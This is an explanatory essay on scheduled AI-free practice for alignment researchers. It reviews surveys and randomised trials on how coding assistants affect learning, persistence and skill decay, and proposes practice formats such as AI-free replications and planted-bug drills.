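# Practising experiment design and coding without AI: formats for alignment researchers

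## What is unassisted practice, and why would alignment researchers schedule it?

Unassisted practice is scheduled work that a person does without generative AI to build or keep a skill. Whoever sets the exercise decides whether to allow documentation, web search and the ordinary features of a code editor. A looser arrangement, tutor-only use, lets the person ask an AI for explanations and hints, but they do all the coding and reasoning themselves.

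Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it is empirical. Researchers train or probe a model, measure its behaviour and draw conclusions from the measurements.

### The steps of an empirical project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a simple classifier can detect a language model's false answers from its activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The researcher first designs the experiment by choosing a model, a set of true and false statements, and a comparison that would show that the classifier responds to falsehood rather than to something that happens to accompany it, such as longer sentences. The researcher then writes code that loads the model, records the activations, trains the classifier and scores it on statements left out of the training.

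Debugging overlaps with coding and is harder than it sounds, because some bugs give no warning. When a program crashes, the error message usually points somewhere near the fault. But if some test statements slip into the training set, the program can run to the end and print an accuracy of 97%, and somebody has to find that number suspicious. In the last step, interpretation, the researcher decides what claim the 97% supports, which models the claim covers, and what further experiment could overturn it.

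### Coding assistants and how much they do

A coding assistant uses a language model to generate code. The simplest kind completes the line a programmer is typing. A chat assistant answers questions, and the programmer copies or adapts the answers. An agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads and edits the project's files, runs the program and works through errors by itself, occasionally stopping for a person's input.

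Anthropic (2025), which develops Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year before, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. The 59% is the share of work in which Claude plays some part, not the share of code it writes. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55% of respondents. In the transcripts, the agent's longest unbroken run of actions averaged 21.2, up from 9.8 six months earlier, and the share of sessions spent planning or designing code rose from 1% to about 10%.

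Newer models have since replaced the ones those figures describe, and developers elsewhere now rely heavily on agents too. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on the 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, more than half of the working developers who use coding agents used them for over 60% of their development tasks in the previous month.

Evidence about alignment researchers is thin. In Anthropic's transcripts, the Alignment & Safety team stood out for front-end work, often charts of its own data, though this was only 7.5% of its use. More tellingly, some staff said their rule of thumb was to hand over tasks where quality matters little, such as "throwaway debug or research code". That is sensible for a product engineer, but in an experiment the throwaway script produces the evidence, so a mistake in it can make the finding wrong.

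### Learning a skill and losing one

The phrase "getting rusty" covers two worries, one about skill formation and one about skill decay. Skill formation is learning a skill for the first time, and the danger is that a newcomer who starts with an agent never learns it. Skill decay is losing a skill through lack of use. A randomised trial on learning an unfamiliar Python library, for instance, concerns only formation, because its participants did not already know the library.

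In Anthropic's interviews, one senior engineer, who learned software engineering "the hard way" before assistants existed, thought that a junior colleague would need deliberate effort to keep growing instead of accepting the model's output. Another admitted to losing skills but did not mind, because they "could come back if they ever needed to". That may be true of skills a person once had, but it doesn't help someone who never learned them. The right practice format therefore depends on experience. Someone who has never written a training loop needs graded tasks and a person to explain the mistakes, whereas someone who wrote dozens before 2024 may need only an occasional afternoon and a blank file, an exercise that could be too hard for a newcomer.

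### The supervision argument

The main reason to practise without AI is to keep the skills needed to check AI systems' work, and this reason holds even if nobody needs to code without AI again. People build those skills by doing the work themselves, so the more they delegate, the worse they become at the checking that safe delegation depends on. Anthropic's staff survey calls this problem the "paradox of supervision".

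The need to check AI output is the best supported of these premises. More than half of Anthropic's respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. In Stack Overflow's annual developer survey (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers who regularly use AI said they spend more time reviewing what it generates. The need could shrink as models improve, or as automated tests and other models take over some of the reviewing, but developers in 2026 still act as if they need to check.

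The evidence that people need to do the work themselves to check it well is mostly testimony. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only a person with experience would recognise as a problem. Stories like this show that experience helps, but not that the experience has to come from writing code. A reviewer might learn to review by reviewing, as many good editors of novels have never written one. A weaker version of the argument could still hold if doing the work adds something to judgement that reading work by other people or a model does not. Testing this requires experiments, since surveys of opinion cannot settle it.

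*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people, 33 of them software engineers and only six researchers or educators. They rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, they reported breaking down problems less, searching documentation less, using a debugger less, talking less with peers about technical problems and having less deep focus. Writing, refactoring and fixing code changed only a little on average. The sample is small and self-selected, and the ratings rely partly on memory, so the sizes of the differences deserve little weight. Still, the pattern suggests that delegating to AI first reduces the work around the code.

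One of Anthropic's interviewees said that people learn from that work because debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of documentation and code that isn't relevant to the fix, which helps them understand how the system works. When an agent goes directly to the fix, the developer skips that reading and doesn't build the same understanding. Similarly, ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* covers a survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist, in which 63% said that AI had reduced how much they learn through hands-on coding.

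All of this comes from software work, and applying it to alignment researchers assumes that experiment code resembles product code in the relevant ways. In one respect the argument probably applies to them more strongly, because users tend to complain about a faulty product, whereas an experiment with a leak in its test set can still produce a publishable number, and there may be no downstream user to notice the error. Alignment researchers also test the same kind of system that writes their code, so a researcher who cannot read that code has to trust the kind of system they are testing.

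### Have the skills worth keeping moved?

Plenty of developers think that this worries about the wrong skills. Programmers once managed memory by hand and wrote in assembly language; most stopped, and software did not collapse. On this view the skill worth having now is directing agents: stating the goal precisely, dividing the work, and judging what comes back. One Anthropic engineer objected that talk of rust assumes coding will someday return to its earlier form, and did not think that it would. Seven in ten of Adaptavist's respondents expect managing agents to become a core skill of software engineering. (A colleague at Anthropic who liked the comparison with older languages added that the move had a price, since most engineers lost their deep understanding of memory.)

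Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) allows a partial test. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the decisions in each transcript. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. The model also rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert under this scheme.

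A session reached "verified success" when the model judged that the user had got what they set out to get and the transcript held at least one hard sign of it, such as a passing test suite, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The results, after adjustment for the kind, value and subject of the task, the month and whether the user worked in software:

| | Novice-rated | More experienced |
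|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

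This result partly supports the opposing view, since a coding background gave users only a small advantage. But knowledge of the problem roughly doubled the success rate, which is evidence against the conclusion that there is nothing left to practise. For an alignment researcher, that knowledge means understanding the experiment itself, including what a control is for, how test data leak, and when an accuracy is suspiciously high. This suggests giving design, debugging and interpretation priority over fluent syntax. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so by this measure a newcomer who stays a novice would miss a lot, while a veteran who slips from expert to intermediate would lose little.

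However, the success measure misses errors that users don't notice, which are the ones that matter to the supervision argument. The leaky classifier with its 97% would count as a verified success, because the code ran and the researcher committed it and probably thanked the agent. A model also rated expertise from the same transcripts that supplied the success scores, so some of the association between expertise and success may come from the rating. The sessions don't show how intermediate users reached that level. If they did so by writing code and running experiments themselves, the analysis is compatible with the worry it seems to answer.

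### Developers who already hold back on purpose

Some people already practise without AI on their own initiative. One of Anthropic's interviewees occasionally chooses not to give Claude a problem it could certainly solve, because "It helps me keep myself sharp." The interviews cannot show how common this habit is, because Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and the survey was not anonymous, which could have made employees less willing to admit avoiding their own company's product.

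IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59% of developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school. Losing job skills was one of the most common reasons, given by 17%. The survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

Most of the 59% who avoid AI must be avoiding it only for particular tasks or moments. Among respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and 62% of all respondents view AI favourably. It is less clear how many avoid AI to protect their skills. The 17% amounts to about one developer in ten if it is a share of the avoiders, or one in six if it is a share of all respondents. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports a 17% figure from the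 same survey for a different motive, fear of being replaced by AI. Respondents also chose to take part, and frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes. The safest reading is that deliberate avoidance is common, but only a minority do it to protect their skills.

### The formats

Skipping the AI assistant now and then leaves to chance which skill gets practised. The formats below fix the task in advance, but they take up research hours.

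- In an AI-free replication, a researcher reproduces a published result from the paper, with their own code and no generative AI.
- In a hand derivation, the researcher works out a mathematical result on paper, for example the gradient of a training objective.
- In a paper design exercise, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the controls and the results that would count against it before any code exists.
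- In unaided coding, the researcher writes a working component, such as a training loop, from an empty file.
- In a planted-bug drill, the practitioner hunts for errors that a colleague has put into working code.
- In an unassisted interview or work trial, a job candidate does tasks like those of the job, for a few hours or for a paid period, without AI.
- On a manual day, a whole team does its ordinary work without generative AI.

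## What do people learn when they work without AI?

All of these formats assume that people who do the work by hand learn or keep something that people who delegate it do not. Researchers have tested the part about learning in randomised trials, where some participants work with an AI, others work without one, and everyone then takes the same test unaided. None of these trials recruited alignment researchers. The trial closest to their daily work had programmers use a library that was new to them.

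### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one job while another waits, for example for a download. Alignment researchers use this style of code to send thousands of prompts to a model at once.

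After a short warm-up without AI, each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everybody had instructions, starter code, a brief explanation of the concepts and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution on request. In early pilots, a quarter or more of the no-AI group used AI anyway, so for the main study Shen and Tamkin used a platform that recorded participants' screens.

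Participants took a quiz immediately afterwards and could not use AI for it. The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. Participants had to explain an idea, work out what some code does, or find what is wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

The AI group averaged 50% and the no-AI group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen did the study as a research fellow. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups). If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). But with 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.3 by the usual approximation, so the true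 effect could be modest or very large. A pilot with 20 people had given an estimate of 1.7.

The AI assistant saved little time. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391), although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished. In the 20-person pilot, the AI group had been clearly faster. Shen and Tamkin saw in the pilot recordings that people without AI were losing time to ordinary Python, such as string formatting, so they added syntax hints for the main study, where most of the speed advantage disappeared.

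Shen and Tamkin describe the result as a 17% lower score, meaning 17 percentage points of the quiz total. Anthropic gives the two averages as 50% and 67%, so the relative shortfall is larger, at about a quarter. But Anthropic's chart puts the no-AI average at about 65%, which would make the gap about 15 points. That agrees with Shen and Tamkin's other figure for the gap, 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4%. These figures cannot all be exact, and neither publication reconciles them.

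The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. Shen and Tamkin preregistered their main analysis but not this one, and the 14 questions were split among three types, so each type had only a few. If the pattern holds up, it matters a good deal for alignment researchers, because much of the work of checking an agent's experiment is finding faults in code that somebody else wrote.

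Of the 52 people in the study, 29 reported seven or more years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. The no-AI group scored higher at every level of experience, but only four people had three years or less. If the finding carries over to research, it would apply to a senior scientist learning an unfamiliar interpretability library as much as to a new hire.

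### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings, noted by hand what each person asked the assistant and when, and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
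| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts; wrote and fixed the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had the AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Had the AI fix or check their code again and again | 31 min | 24% |

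Weighted by group size, the average score was about 69% for the twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns and about 33% for the twelve in the low-scoring patterns. People who had no AI scored about the same as the high-scoring group. On the face of it, the assistant did no harm to people who used it to understand the code, and the whole gap between people with and without AI comes from those who relied on it instead of understanding the code themselves.

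The table is weaker evidence than it looks. A single good guess can noticeably change an average over two people, and the six groups include only 24 of the 26 people in the AI condition. A more serious problem is that participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is lost will repeatedly ask the AI to fix the code and will also do badly on a quiz, and in that case confusion explains both. Anthropic accepts this and claims no causal link between the patterns and the scores. A trial could test tutor-only use directly by randomly assigning people to ask only conceptual questions. In this study, the seven people who worked that way scored about as well as the no-AI group.

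The recordings also show that nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it by hand, and their quiz scores did not differ notably. These groups are again tiny and self-selected, but the comparison gives no evidence that retyping AI-written code helps people keep their skills.

### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin attribute the no-AI group's greater learning to its members running into more errors and resolving them on their own. The median participant without AI encountered three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Only two of the twelve people who finished both tasks without any errors were working without AI.

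Some of those errors were typos, which teach little. Others involved the library's central ideas. In asynchronous Python, calling an async function returns a coroutine, a job that starts only when the program awaits it. A programmer who forgets to await it gets a warning that a coroutine was never awaited. A programmer who passes Trio the coroutine instead of the function itself gets a type error. To fix either, they have to work out the difference between a function and the coroutine it returns. The quiz covered that idea, and the no-AI group met these errors much more often.

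The explanation fits the wide gap on debugging questions, but the trial did not assign errors at random, so it did not test the explanation. People without AI also spent more time actively writing code, so time with the material could explain the gap as well as struggle could. Yet within each group, people who coded for longer scored lower. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably because experienced programmers worked faster and already knew more. The two people who had the AI write their code and then asked it questions had the highest average score of all. That is weak evidence, from only two people, against the view that people must get stuck in order to learn.

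Several features of the trial limit what a research team can learn from it. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, and Anthropic leaves open whether an immediate score predicts skill months later. The participants were paid a flat 150 dollars, didn't need Trio for their jobs, and were told to work as fast as they could, all of which gave them reason to hand the work to the AI. One said afterwards that the time limit had made them act in a way that was not "representative to my normal workflow". The assistant was also a chat window, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents need even less from the user, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test anyone on a skill the person already had.

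### Answers and hints in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. It compared practice without AI to practice with two kinds of AI help. According to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on exercises, and then they sat a closed-book exam with closely matching problems.

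The classes differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their notes and textbook. Other classes had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same chat with instructions to give hints but not answers. Those instructions also included the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

During practice, GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the control students, and GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, and GPT Tutor students scored about the same. This 17% is a relative fall, unlike the one in the Trio trial. The control students averaged 32.1%, and GPT Base lowered that by 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, so the effect is much smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin measured.

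GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its errors don't seem to explain the exam results. The rate of faulty reasoning on a practice problem made no detectable difference to how GPT Base students did on the matching exam problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chat as a crutch and so never engaged with the material.

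The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control students, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. GPT Tutor students had scored more than twice as high as the control students in practice, but they did no better on the exam. Practice scores and students' impressions were therefore both poor guides to what they had learned. Teenagers revising school mathematics are very different from researchers, but a team that judged its practice sessions by how productive they felt could make the same mistake.

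### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform when AI help is removed without notice. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through an online research platform for three experiments. In each, about half the participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar was preloaded with each problem and, for fraction problems, its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. Everyone was then given three more problems to do without AI. Pay did not depend on the score and wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants who skipped a problem were choosing not to try.

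| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their original fractions experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but AI users could reach three by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 control participants and only six of the 191 with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment, they screened people with a short pretest before anyone had the AI, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The gap in problems solved shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the gap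 in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.239). The evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing the AI is therefore better than the evidence that they give up more, although the paper's title mentions persistence first.

Liu and colleagues think the skipping result was weak because people used the AI differently. Of the participants with AI in the improved experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, who never had AI. The remaining 12% had ignored the assistant, and they solved 89%. They had practised in nearly the same way as the control group, so most of the difference must come from the people themselves. Perhaps those who ignored the assistant were more determined, in a way that the pretest of three easy fractions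 did not pick up. If so, the people who asked for answers probably also differed from the start, and some of their lower score has nothing to do with the AI. The same doubt applies to the six patterns in the Trio trial.

The adults in the fractions experiments had shown that they could do simple fractions, and ten minutes is too short to forget them, so the drop is not skill decay. The harder problems did offer some practice, so a failure to learn explains part of the drop, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel more laborious, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they are capable of. They did not test either idea, and they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A researcher who closes the assistant after a morning of heavy use might find the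 next hour of work harder as a result, but that is a guess based on people doing fractions.

### Studies that found no harm, or a benefit

The trials described so far all found some downside when people used AI to get answers. Other work suggests the opposite, and some of it is about programming, which is closer to research than fractions are.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, searched for studies up to early December 2025 that compared learning to program with and without AI. They found ten, with 1,069 participants, mostly university students. The pooled effect on exam scores was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with a small harm, no effect or a moderate benefit. Results also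 varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

Much of that disagreement depended on whether students could use AI during the exam. In the three studies where the AI group kept its assistant, the effect was large, at 0.76, but this reflects what students can do with an assistant. Where students took the exam without one, the effect was close to zero, at −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. This second figure is the relevant one for unassisted skill. Its interval includes a harm like the one Bastani and colleagues measured, but an average harm as large as the one in the Trio trial is well outside it.

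The courses showed little harm and the hour with Trio showed a lot, but neither result is a reason to dismiss the other. The courses may have done less harm because they last for weeks and include lectures, exercises and classmates, so a student who delegates one assignment can still learn the material somewhere else. Participants in the Trio trial had one hour and no other teacher. It is also possible that the studies in the meta-analysis missed a real effect. Six of the ten did not assign students at random, and Maier and colleagues note that many studies recorded who had access to the AI but not who used it, which tends to shrink any measured difference. The search closed before Shen and Tamkin published, so the meta-analysis could not include their trial.

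*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues) describes a larger trial, with 5,831 students from 146 countries in a free online programming course for beginners. In the fourth week, the researchers gave a random 60% of the students a GPT-4 chat inside the course, with instructions meant to stop it from giving out solutions, and told them about it by email. An optional exam followed nine days later. Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chat before the exam. Exam takers with access averaged 87.0, and those without it averaged 86.1. Nie and colleagues estimate that using the chat raised a student's exam score by 6.8 percentage points.

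That estimate is fragile because calculations of this kind normally assume that offering a tool affects scores only through people using it. Here the offer cut exam attendance from about 48% to 44% and also lowered homework completion, although more than 85% of the students who received it never opened the chat. The offer evidently changed behaviour in some other way, and it may have changed which students took the exam. The fall in attendance is the firmer result because it comes straight from the random assignment. It means that offering an AI can reduce effort on voluntary work even among people who do not use it. An organisation that makes unassisted practice optional might keep that in mind, although unpaid beginners in an online course drop out far more readily than staff do.

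The clearest benefit of AI help comes from mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in four areas of mathematics, in which 274 participants received help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. Gains were smaller with the tutors' help than with ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

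Here the comparison group had no help at all, whereas the Turkish control students had notes and a textbook, and the programmers without AI had instructions and web search. That difference may explain much of the apparent conflict. People learn more with AI help than from practice with no explanation, and about as much with AI hints as from practice with decent materials. People who get answers from an AI do worse than those who practise with such materials, at least on a test soon afterwards. Differences between subjects and age groups may also matter, and no single trial has compared all these conditions. Still, a researcher who starts with an empty file and no way of finding out what went wrong is closer to the group that gained 1.85% than to the programmers who learned Trio without AI.

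### First learning and maintenance

Nearly all of this evidence is about learning new skills. It supports the claim that people who have an AI produce the answers while they learn something new will do worse on a test without AI straight afterwards. If findings from developers and students carry over to alignment researchers, this would apply to a new researcher's first training loop or anyone's first week with an unfamiliar library. It is much less certain whether the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues cite one randomised trial on this question, Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), which found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. These trials provide no evidence against asking an AI for hints or explanations while learning.

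The evidence on maintaining skills comes from other professions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they had worked with AI during colonoscopies. The paper's title refers to a "deskilling risk". The endoscopists were trained people doing a familiar task, so they are a better match than students for a researcher who wrote experiment code for years and now delegates it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients, staff or workload could also explain a decline, and Liu and colleagues count it among the correlational evidence. The comparison is also limited because spotting growths on a screen is mostly a visual skill, unlike debugging.

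According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they can still fly safely when it fails. The recommendation is a precaution and doesn't measure how fast pilots lose skill or how much hand-flying prevents the loss.

The persistence experiments used skills that people already had, but a drop after ten minutes with an AI cannot show what a year of delegation does. Even if the colonoscopy finding is right and trained people do get worse, none of these studies tested whether an occasional afternoon without AI would stop the decline. For an experienced researcher who wants to keep a skill, the case for unassisted practice rests on one observational study in medicine, the example of pilots, and engineers' reports that it keeps them sharp.

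## How often, how hard and with what feedback should someone practise?

Psychologists have studied practice for more than a century, mostly with word lists, trivia, school mathematics and physical skills. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments on researchers writing experiment code, so how well the results apply to them depends on how similar the tasks are.

### Producing an answer instead of reading it

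Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered, without feedback. Five minutes later, the students who had reread recalled 81% of the ideas, against 75% for those who had practised recalling. A week later, the students who had practised recalling remembered 56%, against 42% for those who had reread.

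In the closely related generation effect, people remember an answer better if they produce it than if they read it. Slamecka and Graf described the effect in 1978 after experiments in which some people read pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter f and had to come up with "fast" themselves. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies and found that producing answers improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations compared with reading them.

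A training loop is the code that repeatedly feeds data to a model, measures its error and adjusts its parameters. Reading a training loop written by an AI agent is close to rereading a passage. Understanding the code at the time is a poor guide to whether the researcher could write it a month later. Copying it out by hand probably adds little, judging by the people who retyped the AI's code in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

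*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing some of this effort back into ordinary AI-assisted work. Its prototype, SHIELD, collects a coding agent's stated reasons for each change, picks out a concept that the developer probably doesn't know, and queues a question about it. The developer answers in their own words whenever they like. If the answer shows a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and then asks another question to check that the lesson worked. Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether developers learn from it, and a question about code on the screen tests understanding more than memory. Still, a team could copy the idea without the software by having a colleague ask about last month's code.

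### When beginners should read first

The generation effect requires that people be able to generate the answer. Slamecka and Graf gave their participants a clue that made the word easy to find. A newcomer who starts with an empty file and doesn't know how a training loop works has no such clue.

In 1985, Sweller and Cooper had some algebra students alternate between studying worked examples, which show every step of the solution, and solving similar problems. Other students solved all the problems themselves. The students with worked examples needed less time and made fewer errors on similar problems afterwards, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. The usual explanation is that beginners who are searching for the next step have little attention left to notice the pattern that connects the steps.

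In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues followed trade apprentices learning to program industrial control circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but with more training this advantage disappeared and then reversed. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. A person who already knows the steps gains little from reading them and misses the chance to practise recalling them.

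The two top scorers among Shen and Tamkin's AI users may have done so well because they were in effect using the AI's code as a worked example.

A newcomer might therefore begin with a complete, well-commented training loop, explain each line to a colleague, rebuild the loop with some lines missing, and only then start from an empty file. An experienced researcher should start with the empty file. But expertise is specific to the skill, so someone who has trained small models for ten years may be a beginner at training one across 64 processors, and if so should read a good example first. A short attempt is a better guide than years of employment to whether someone needs an example. They need one if they cannot say what the next few lines have to do.

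### Practice, ordinary work and feedback

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argue that daily work is a poor place to improve. A batter might face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, one or two of which test a particular weakness, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher. Deadlines and the consequences of mistakes also push workers towards methods they already trust.

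"The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) defines deliberate practice as activities designed, usually by a teacher, to improve performance. According to the paper, such practice is effective when the learner makes an effort to improve, the task fits what the learner already knows, feedback is immediate and informative, and the learner repeats the same or similar tasks. Without adequate feedback, it reports, even highly motivated people improve only minimally.

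Feedback is the hardest of these conditions to meet in experiment code, because some bugs, like leaked test data, produce no error message. In PyTorch, gradients add up from one step to the next unless the code clears them. If it doesn't, the program still runs, and the model may even improve for a while. A person practising alone could repeat this mistake for months. They need a way to check their work, such as a correct training loop with a known result to compare it with, or a colleague who reads the code the same day.

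Deliberate practice is tiring. Ericsson and colleagues claim that it isn't inherently enjoyable, and that people rarely start it spontaneously and can sustain it for only a limited time each day. This favours scheduling short sessions over relying on people to practise unprompted.

The larger claim, that practice accounts for most of the difference between experts and everyone else, has held up badly. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Accumulated hours of deliberate practice explained 12% of the variance in performance between people, and the share depended heavily on the field.

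| Field | Variance explained by hours of deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

The figure for professions is the closest to research, but it comes from only seven results covering 321 people. Practice hours explained more of the variance in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency (4%), and research is not very predictable. Hours that people estimated in interviews explained 20% of the variance, but hours logged at the time explained 5%, which suggests that estimates from memory exaggerate the role of practice.

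These percentages compare people with each other, so they don't measure how much one person would gain from practising. If everyone in a profession practised equally, hours would explain none of the differences in their performance, even if nobody could do the job without practice. Macnamara and colleagues also measured the amount of practice but not its quality. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a researcher who practises for 500 hours will overtake a more able colleague who practises for 100. It does little to weaken the case for the four conditions, which concern how to spend an hour of practice and are based mostly on laboratory studies of learning.

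### How fast do unused skills fade?

How much someone needs to practise depends on how much skill they lose without it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from people who learned a task, stopped using it and were tested later. On average, they scored about one standard deviation lower than just after training. After more than a year, the loss grew to about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person would score lower than roughly nine in ten people did just after training.

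The average loss did not rise steadily between those points. It was 1.03 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.42 after three to six months. Skills don't recover through disuse, so the tasks tested at each interval must have differed. The figure for more than a year comes from only three results, and 88% of all the results come from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 in research on workplace training, and no clear linear relation between loss and time.

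*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, gives steadier estimates. It pools 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats time without practice as a continuous variable. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and about 13 months for speed. For experiment code, the loss of accuracy is more worrying because researchers may not notice it as readily as a loss of speed.

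Those estimates cover skills with a physical component, such as surgical procedures. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, excludes reciting the steps of a procedure, because a person can know the steps and still be unable to carry them out. Most of the skill in writing a training loop is knowing what to type and why. Arthur and colleagues found that skills decayed more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75), so coding skill might fade faster than the 6.5-month estimate suggests.

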